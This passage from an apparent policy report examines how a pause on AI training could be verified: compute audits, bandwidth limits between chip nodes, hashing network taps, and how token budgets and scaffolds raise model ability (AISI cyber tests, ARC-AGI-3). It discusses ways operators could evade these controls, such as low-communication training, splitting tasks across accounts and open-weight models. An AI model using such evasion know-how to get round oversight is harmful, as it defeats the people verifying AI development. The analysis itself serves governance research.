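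To enforce the rules, third-party or government auditors would work inside the companies with the same access as a privileged employee. They would check that the compute a company reports as external inference is actually used for that. The forecasters think that if the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough without more technical measures.

Under Larsen and Dean's audit scheme, a company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, hours used, person responsible, and model or data involved. Software and people would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The company would then publish the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute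 Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs something like this, including plans that do not mention compute. An auditor has to establish that the visible chips are doing what the company reports and that there are no hidden ones.

Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the basic audit method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to distort their figures. With additional measures, they think the error could be about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error is larger than the entire 5% that the August proposal leaves for capabilities research, so an auditor could not tell a company that kept to its allowance from one that used twice as much. The 100% rule is easier to audit in one respect, because the auditor only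 has to determine whether a job serves an outside customer, not what a piece of research is for.

On-site auditors may be enough for one country's companies, but they are less likely to satisfy a rival government. The AI Futures Project expects that if the United States and China agreed to a pause without preparation, each might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time, because neither could show the other what the chips were doing. Halting training would then also halt much of the use of existing models. Continuing deployment under an international ceiling therefore requires a check that works between countries that distrust each other.

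### How an inspector could tell training from inference

Large training runs use many copies of the model at once. Each copy processes different examples and calculates a correction, called a gradient, for every weight. The copies then exchange their gradients, average them and all make the same update, so they stay identical. This exchange happens at every step, and each copy's gradients contain about as much data as the model.

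Copies of a model that serve customers, unlike copies being trained together, don't have to exchange data with each other. Each one receives and produces text independently. An inspector could therefore check for training by measuring how much data passes between nodes, where a node is a group of closely wired chips that holds one copy of the model. Traffic inside a node is heavy during both training and serving, because the chips share the work of running a single large model.

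Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work through the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient, each node sends about 1.34×10^12 bytes at every step and receives the same amount. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.34×10^12 / 10 ≈ 2.7×10^11 bytes per second

For inference, they take a node of 72 chips, each handling up to about 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, the traffic is

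72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4×10^6 bytes per second

They round these to 10^11 and 10^6. The estimates are loose because step times vary widely, but the gap would still be very large if either were off by a factor of ten.

Inspectors might be able to prevent training by capping the connection speed between nodes. At 1 MB per second, one exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than two weeks instead of a few seconds, and a full training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The inspectors would not need to see the company's weights, code or data.

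Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already described how this could work in a real data center. They proposed dividing the chips into nodes of about 128, with special network equipment between them. A physical switch would allow either a very slow connection or a normal fast one, and inspectors could confirm its position with cameras and unannounced visits. In their example, training Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B would need 131 GB/s in each direction between nodes, while inference would need about 85 KB/s, some 1.5 million times less.

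Researchers have developed training methods that require much less communication, so Scher and Thiergart did not rely on all of that gap. They assumed that such methods could cut the traffic ten-thousandfold, to about 13 MB/s, and set the limit a hundred times lower than that, at 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s). Loading the Llama model onto the chips at that speed would take about 75 days, so they suggested letting operators use the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. They present all these figures as illustrations, and note that because the arrangement consists of replaceable equipment, operators could undo it quickly if a country left the treaty.

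### The prototype of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version with two nodes, each containing two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by an ordinary network cable. A small program on each node counted the bytes going in and out. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and the MIRI treaty, supervised the project.

In the first comparison, training produced an average of about 1 GB/s between the nodes and inference about 10 KB/s, a difference of roughly 100,000 times. In further runs they fine-tuned two language models of different designs, and the traffic averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. The measured gap is close to the one they had calculated for DeepSeek-R1:

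| Model and set-up | Traffic during training | Traffic during inference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 128-chip nodes, calculated | 131 GB/s each way | 85 KB/s | about 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, 72-chip nodes, calculated | about 270 GB/s both ways | 1.4 MB/s | about 190,000 |
| Small models, 2-chip nodes, measured | about 1 GB/s | 10 KB/s | about 100,000 |

On their cluster, a hard limit of 1 MB/s would have kept the training runs from finishing in any reasonable time.

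Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether a service that generates images or videos could look like training under such limits, since these files are much larger than text. They used one model that makes images of about a million pixels and another that makes five-second videos. Traffic stayed under 1 MB/s for both. At one request every two seconds, image traffic peaked near 700 KB/s. Video needed less because each clip takes so long to compute that the node sends data only occasionally.

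For images, though, the margin is small. The same service would have exceeded the limit at twice the request rate, and its traffic was already well above the 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggested. Even the text traffic in the DeepSeek-R1 example, 1.4 MB/s, would exceed a 1 MB/s limit without compression. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting each cluster's limit according to its work and letting operators negotiate a higher one if they can show they need it. At 10 MB/s, an operator could serve far more images and ordinary training would still be infeasible, but the limit would be close to the 13 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimated for training methods that communicate very little.

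Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one such method on the prototype. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model with DiLoCo, a published technique in which each node trains separately and the nodes combine their results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. The total data exchanged fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, and training still progressed. But the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the limit, and the monitoring system flagged them. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only a basic version of one method on two nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not know whether anyone could complete a dangerous training run with substantially less traffic.

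Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent improvement in AI systems. It consists largely of inference, so the check has a smaller difference to rely on between training a model and running one.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many other ways the test was unrealistic. They used four older-generation chips, whereas production systems spread a model over dozens. The connections between chips within each node were about twenty times slower than in a good training cluster. The models fitted on one or two chips, and the workloads were standard benchmarks without the efficiency tricks that companies use when serving customers. They did not test the many small experiments that take up much of AI companies' compute, or uses of AI chips outside AI, such as weather simulation. Loading a model also broke the limit, but they think a trusted server could solve this by checking the weights before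 passing them on.

The most serious limitation is that the monitoring program ran on the operator's own machines, so the inspector had to take the operator's word for the readings. A company could use the software today to back up a voluntary promise, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that installing it would take a few weeks of engineering. They do not consider it fit for production, let alone for a treaty between rival powers.

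### Recording what the chips are doing

Inspectors also cannot tell which model is running by counting bytes. An unapproved new model serving customers produces the same sort of traffic as an approved old one. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that the shares of training and inference alone are too coarse a measure for an agreement between governments, and that inspectors need evidence about individual pieces of work.

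That evidence would come from network taps, devices on the cables that carry data in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes taps for a whole data center. Each tap calculates a hash of the data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data and that nobody can use to reconstruct the data. The inspector stores the hashes without receiving any customer's messages, and the operator keeps the data.

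Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data to an isolated facility on the site, where computers run the same model on the same input and check whether the output matches the recorded one. Only the verdict leaves the facility. If the operator had passed off another job as customer service on an approved model, the results would not match. To protect the operator, a passive splitter in the outgoing cable copies everything the tap sends, so the operator can see that it sends only hashes.

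The inspector does not need to check everything. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many millions of records there are. A government that would suffer badly from being caught might not take that risk.

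So far this is a design, not a working system. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They leave several problems to others, including finding undeclared data centers, guarding the declared ones and repeating a model's calculation exactly, which is hard because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. Cankaya thinks that, to be politically acceptable, a complete system should cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth. The taps would record far more than a bandwidth limit does, and would require a correspondingly greater political commitment.

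### What a larger demonstration would have to show

The next test should run large models across current chips, in nodes as large as the ones companies use, and serve real customers' requests for several weeks. It should measure how often legitimate inference breaks the limit and how much slower the service becomes. The 2026 prototype provides little evidence on either point, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated the requests themselves at a steady rate and chose the thresholds partly by looking at the graphs.

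A team independent of the designers would have to measure how much useful training remains possible under the limit, including training that uses reinforcement learning and the best low-communication methods. Scher and Thiergart aimed for a hundredfold slowdown. At that rate, a three-month training run would take 25 years, which no company would attempt. A tenfold slowdown would be less convincing, because a determined government might accept a run of two and a half years.

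The team should also test the resulting models, because traffic between nodes is only a proxy for training, which is itself a proxy for ability. If a small amount of permitted or undetected training still made an old model much better at, say, finding security flaws, the ceiling would have failed even if the limit worked as designed. None of the prototype's measurements show whether this would happen. For use between governments, the demonstration would also need measuring equipment that each side can check for itself.

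Even a successful demonstration would apply only to the training methods in use at the time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a three-month run falls by a factor of a hundred in a little over four years, and a cluster slowed a hundredfold could then complete it in three months. If they become ten times as efficient each year, this takes two years. Reserving all compute for customers would delay these improvements because company researchers would have no chips for experiments, but a bandwidth limit alone would not, since small experiments fit inside a single node. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the main verification measures might take about a year to install, and governments could use the time they gain to develop sturdier ones. But the paper finds no fundamental reason why bandwidth limits would slow research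 once AI systems can invent new algorithms quickly.

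## One model with a larger computing budget: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

Even under a ban on training, customers could pay for a model to work longer on each task. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measured how much this extra work changes what a model can do. Its researchers kept the weights fixed and varied the token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may process on one task.

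AISI published its first results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, after joint work with the security company Irregular. Evaluators had kept token budgets small to save money. Extra tokens rarely helped older models, which soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake. But since November 2025, new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

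### Seven benchmarks and one procedure

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks):

- TerminalBench, where an agent does jobs by typing commands
- SWE-Bench Pro, which uses programming tasks from real software projects
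- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, with expert questions from many disciplines
- HealthBench, where a grader marks answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors

They also used AISI's earlier data from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026. One cyber test is a suite of 71 short, self-contained tasks. The other, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

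On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so that the run could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if a second AI model judged that the first was repeating itself. Each model made five runs per task in which it learned after each answer whether it was right, and five in which it learned only that the system had saved the answer.

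### The capability curve

A conventional test gives one score at one budget. McFadyen and colleagues drew a capability curve, which plots the score against the number of tokens allowed. They did not need a new run for every budget. They let each run continue to a high limit and noted κᵢ, the number of tokens at which run i first reached its best score sᵢ. With N runs, the height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

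S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ·[κᵢ ≤ t]

The square bracket equals 1 if the run had reached its best score within t tokens, and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, four out of five runs solve a task, after 400,000, 2 million, 6 million and 20 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The curve is at 20% for a budget of one million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped there would report a weak model, but it rises to 60% for 10 million and 80% for 20 million or more.

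A curve built this way can never fall, because each run is scored on its best answer, even if the model later replaced that answer with a worse one. A user who cannot recognise the right answer would get worse results than the curve shows. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it. The curves are therefore most realistic for work that someone can check, for instance by running a program.

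The table shows the six models' average gains, in percentage points, when the budget rose from the top of the range evaluators usually allow to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
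| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Results varied widely between models within the two large averages, and FrontierMath had only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it was not.

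The software gains in the table look much smaller than the gain AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), where raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. The two measurements start from different budgets. Most of the range from 1 to 10 million tokens falls within the budget evaluators already allow for these tests, and the table counts only gains beyond that budget. AISI also does not specify whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. A model that scored 40% would rise to 50% in the first case and to 65% in the second.

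### Cyber tasks and the attack range

On the short cyber tasks, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of all the tasks (about six in a suite of 71) needed more than 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one.

Each doubling of the token budget brings the same gain, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase. Getting the same gain again would take another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens, which would cost about $200 a run at the same price per token. A government or a criminal group could easily afford this for a task it cared about, but an evaluator who has to repeat hundreds of tasks many times might not be able to.

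AISI also converted the results into time horizons, but at 80% reliability instead of 50%. At the frontier, this horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Across models released over the previous year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. For example, if a horizon doubled every 4.7 months, one growing 60% faster would double about every 2.9 months.

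The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon comes from extending a fitted curve past the data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token cap for its long-running trend partly because the newest models succeed so often without a cap that it cannot calculate a horizon.

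In a separate study of longer tasks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the operator.

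The 59% gain is almost certainly relative. At 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps. A gain of 59 percentage points would add about 19 steps, raising its average well above the 22 steps of the best single run. A relative gain of 59% would raise the average to about 15.6 steps.

Newer models made a much larger difference than larger token budgets in this study. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later. Using ten times as many tokens raised the average at most 1.6-fold. A ban on new training would have prevented the gains from newer models but not those from larger token budgets.

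AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole exercise, but only about 6 for the 22 steps completed in the best run, because the remaining steps were longer. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole exercise to 20 hours. On the industrial system, the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Within a few months, newer models had completed both exercises. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial exercise in 3 of 10. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The results therefore do not show how the models would perform against a company watching for intruders.

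### Why long tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the human working time for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship is roughly a power law:

N = k × T^β

Here N is the number of tokens, T is the time a skilled person would take, k is a constant, and the fitted values of β range from about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields. AISI's examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task rise faster than the fitted law would give, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

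One can turn the formula round to find the longest task that fits into a budget of B tokens:

T_max = (B/k)^(1/β)

Suppose a one-hour task needs at least a million tokens and β is 1. A budget of 2.5 million tokens then rules out every task longer than two and a half hours, however capable the model is. One-hour tasks still get a full attempt. A budget of 50 million tokens raises that limit to 50 hours. The longest tasks therefore fail first under a fixed budget, and an evaluator may mistake a lack of tokens for a lack of ability.

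*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains the smooth overall curve in a similar way. As an agent's token budget grows, its chance of solving any one task rises in an S-shape, within a fairly narrow range of budgets. If those ranges are spread out across a benchmark's tasks, each larger budget brings more tasks within reach, and the overall success rate rises steadily.

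A model can still fail a task when it has enough tokens. The power law implies that a budget 20 times larger would let models complete tasks at least 20 times as long if tokens were the only obstacle, but the frontier horizon in AISI's tests grew only sevenfold. The models presumably failed the remaining tasks because they lacked some skill or made mistakes they could not recover from.

The number of tokens a task needs also falls as models improve. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used far more tokens on that test, up to a billion, and made progress on work that would take an engineer weeks.

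### Where more tokens did not help

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing a calculation, and a model answering a medical question has no such check. Alternatively, the automatic grader may not give better answers higher scores, or the scaffold may suit the test badly. The models' best answers did score about 14 points higher than their first, so they could improve, but they did not need many tokens to do it.

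Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelling off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the test ended. By that standard, every model was still improving on TerminalBench and on the short cyber tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

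Two other sources point to limits on the gains from a larger budget. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that in every period it examined, performance stopped rising past some number of tokens, although that number grew over time. It also estimated that a model trained with a tenth of another's compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match it. *EdgeBench* (2026) cites a long coding contest in which AI agents levelled off while strong human programmers kept improving.

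MIRI's exchange rate between training and inference compute also applies to the treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP. A model trained at the cap could match one trained with ten times as much compute if its users ran 25 times as much inference, but only on tasks where more inference still improved its performance.

AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A company that replaces one model with the next therefore loses some abilities while gaining more, and an average score or time horizon does not show the losses.

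On average, newer models gained more from large budgets. On the short cyber tasks, newer models' scores almost always rose more steeply as the budget grew. The pattern was weaker on TerminalBench and FrontierMath and nearly absent on the other three benchmarks. How much a model with frozen weights can still gain from a larger budget therefore depends on when it was frozen. A model frozen in 2024 would soon have stopped making progress as its budget grew, whereas one frozen in 2026 could keep making progress over tens of millions of tokens.

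### Limiting the budget itself

If a model's ability depends on its computing budget, a government might try to cap ability by capping the budget. AISI's work gives some support for this. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, many models that could otherwise do tasks that take an expert a day would manage only those that take an hour or two. Deployment could still grow, because any number of people could use the models for short tasks. But the limit would also block long, harmless jobs, such as moving a hospital's records to new software.

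To prevent superintelligence, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed legal limits on inference in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Training and inference together could use no more than 10^27 FLOP to produce any AI output, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. An international agency could later raise or lower both limits.

The essay's *Appendixes* define what counts towards these limits. The count covers every computation that could have changed a given output, including the computation behind any other AI models' outputs that went into it. A system's speed is the computation behind each new output divided by the time since the last one. By this definition, a million copies serving separate customers would not count as one system, but a team of copies that read each other's work would. Use could therefore grow without breaking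 the speed limit.

Aguirre would enforce the limits through the chips. Many phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software, and he argues that AI chips could use similar features to report how much they compute and to stop unless they regularly receive a new permission. The chip seller could issue these permissions at first, and the international agency would receive the usage reports directly. The requirement would apply to connected clusters above 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100 chips. He thinks the supply chain is narrow enough that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate.

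These limits are far too high to hold today's models at their current capability. A model does roughly two operations per active weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion active weights needs about 10^19 operations for 50 million tokens. A system at Aguirre's speed limit could perform these in a tenth of a second. Even if this estimate is a thousand times too low, AISI's largest runs on the short cyber tasks would be legal.

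Even a much lower speed limit would allow a large token budget. A model that processes only 100 tokens a second gets through 50 million in less than six days. That delay might matter to an attacker with a deadline, but it would not matter for most long projects. To hold ability down, the rule would have to limit the total number of tokens used on each task, and someone would have to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

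In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari compares the training-compute thresholds of the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them imposes duties on inference. The paper sorts twenty ways of governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each is. For fifteen of them, large AI providers already sell or use the underlying technology. One person assigned most of the ratings, and a second person checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

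Token budgets depend mainly on two of the fifteen. All four providers that Ansari examined already count the tokens in every request for billing, and limit how many each customer may use per minute. A regulator could order them to lower these limits, which would require no new equipment. At present the limits do little to restrain a long task. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, so 50 million tokens take about 28 hours. At the highest published rate, 10 million a minute, they take five minutes.

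### Cheaper tokens, split tasks and open models

How quickly a budget ceiling weakens depends on the unit the rule uses. A limit in dollars would weaken fastest. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score. At that rate, a result that costs $60 today would cost less than $5 next year.

Price cuts don't affect a limit set in tokens, but the limit weakens when models need fewer tokens for the same work. On four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues could measure this, newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens than older ones. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than those by GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token. A ban on new models would prevent further savings of this kind, though better scaffolds could still reduce token use.

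A limit on operations per second has a similar weakness, because over time smaller models can do what larger ones did before. Aguirre acknowledges that his caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that better algorithms may make them irrelevant or force governments to tighten them.

Users could also get round a limit by dividing the work. AISI's long runs consisted of stretches of work joined by summaries. A customer who reaches the limit on one account could save such a summary and continue on another account or with another company, and each provider would see only a modest task. Under Aguirre's definition, the pieces would in principle be counted together, because the later output depends on the earlier one. But the count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, so a few edits between sessions might restart it.

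Providers could make this harder by checking customers' identities and sharing records, though this would somewhat reduce customers' privacy. Ansari considers limits on use adequate against users with few resources, but finds the controls in general much weaker against well-funded ones. Against a government that runs models on its own machines, seventeen of the twenty mechanisms fail outright, and the other three, including limits on use, offer only partial protection.

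Open-weight models are the simplest way around a token limit, because no provider counts their users' tokens. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's earlier tests. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models whose success rate was still rising at 50 million tokens. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a limit that applies only to commercial providers would delay a new ability by about half a year. After that, anyone with enough chips could run a comparable model for as long as they liked.

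Aguirre's chip permissions are meant to apply no matter who owns the model, but his threshold of about 1,000 H100s is too high to cover people who run open models on small groups of chips. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 fit in the memory of sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that even MIRI's treaty would leave outside declared facilities. To enforce a token budget on open models, a government would have to meter far smaller machines than either proposal covers.

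## Changing the tools and software around a model: ARC-AGI-3 and live internet access

A limit on tokens does not determine which tools a model can use while it works, such as a file for notes, a way to run code or an internet connection. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. In November 2026, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the test's standard software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

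### What the games ask of a player

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. Each game is turn-based, takes place on a two-dimensional grid, and comes without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

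People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with this baseline, so a model that wins by trying everything scores badly. An ordinary person would score well below 100%; OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

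Models first scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both leading models in spring 2026.

### Two ways of connecting the same model

A language model keeps nothing between requests except what the surrounding software sends back to it. ARC Prize's standard harness (or scaffold) sends back notes that the model wrote. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises the older parts of long conversations, a step known as compaction that AISI's scaffold also used.

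In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at the simple games in ARC-AGI-3 (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

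The table shows this result and three later ones. OpenAI measured the GPT-5.6 Sol result itself, using the public games, which are harder than the ones ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 points |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
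| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to the maximum. In the standard harness, where the model kept only its notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. With the adapter, which preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The model did much better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness, so more reasoning on each turn could not make up for losing the earlier reasoning. The runs with the adapter also cost less at every level.

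### What the gap says about the model

The later models had to be able to explore, infer rules and plan to get their results, and their scores with the standard harness understated those abilities. The adapter contains no information about the games, and much the same features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%. The Next Web's headline when GPT-6 Astra came out, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in crediting the software with the result.

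The standard score also depends on the software around the model. Any test of a model on a long task needs software to pass text back and forth, and the software used here removes something OpenAI trains its models to rely on. A model trained to write good notes would lose less. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI's July post by saying its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use the standard harness for ranking models. The higher score matters more for judging whether a model exceeds a ceiling, because customers use the model with its memory features on. ARC Prize has reported both scores since September.

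Even a score of 100% is limited evidence of how well a model would do on work outside the test. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The test also cannot measure further improvement from better software, because GPT-6.2 Astra already has a perfect score.

### How a scaffold adds ability

A language model produces only text. To let it use a tool, a developer writes software that checks the text for a request in an agreed form, runs the matching program and adds the result to what the model reads next. In the summer of 2026, the team Tufa Labs won a prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest for open-source systems with a small open model that plays the contest's games by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the system turns the state of the game into Python variables. The model can then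 write a short program to search for a route through a maze, instead of tracing thousands of possible paths in words and losing track.

Memory lets an agent use the results of earlier steps in later ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that saves confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's working text fills up and has to start again. The files also help the agent plan. It tests one idea about the game in a short batch of actions, records the outcome and chooses the next test, so it doesn't commit to a long sequence of moves based on a wrong guess.

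The remaining piece is checking and retrying. *ARC Prize 2025* is the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) covers what it calls refinement loops, in which a system improves an answer repeatedly in response to feedback. Simple arithmetic shows how much this can help on long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, a check catches a share c of the failures, and the system retries once after each failure it catches. The chance of getting a step right becomes

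p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × p

If p is 95% and the check catches 80% of failures, p′ is 98.8%. That looks like a small gain, but a task of 20 steps now succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%. A task of 100 steps succeeds 30% of the time instead of less than 1%. (This assumes that failures are independent and that the check never rejects correct work.)

The model can write some of this software itself. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model execute code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. For the maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. A rule that withheld specialised tools but allowed code execution would have achieved little here, because the model made those tools itself.

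Some harnesses add ability only where a person has already solved the problem. The Decoder reports a test, done with Duke University, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its builders' strategies for the known game, and they didn't transfer. A harness like this can push a model past a ceiling on one narrow task, but someone must build a new one for each new task. General-purpose memory and code execution help on many tasks, so they matter much more to anyone trying to hold a ceiling.

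### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare, and neither a time horizon nor a puzzle score relates directly to a cap on training compute. In 2023 Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They called it the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG:

CEG = C* / C₀

C₀ is the training compute of the model that uses the technique. C* is the training compute a similar model would need to reach the same score without the technique.

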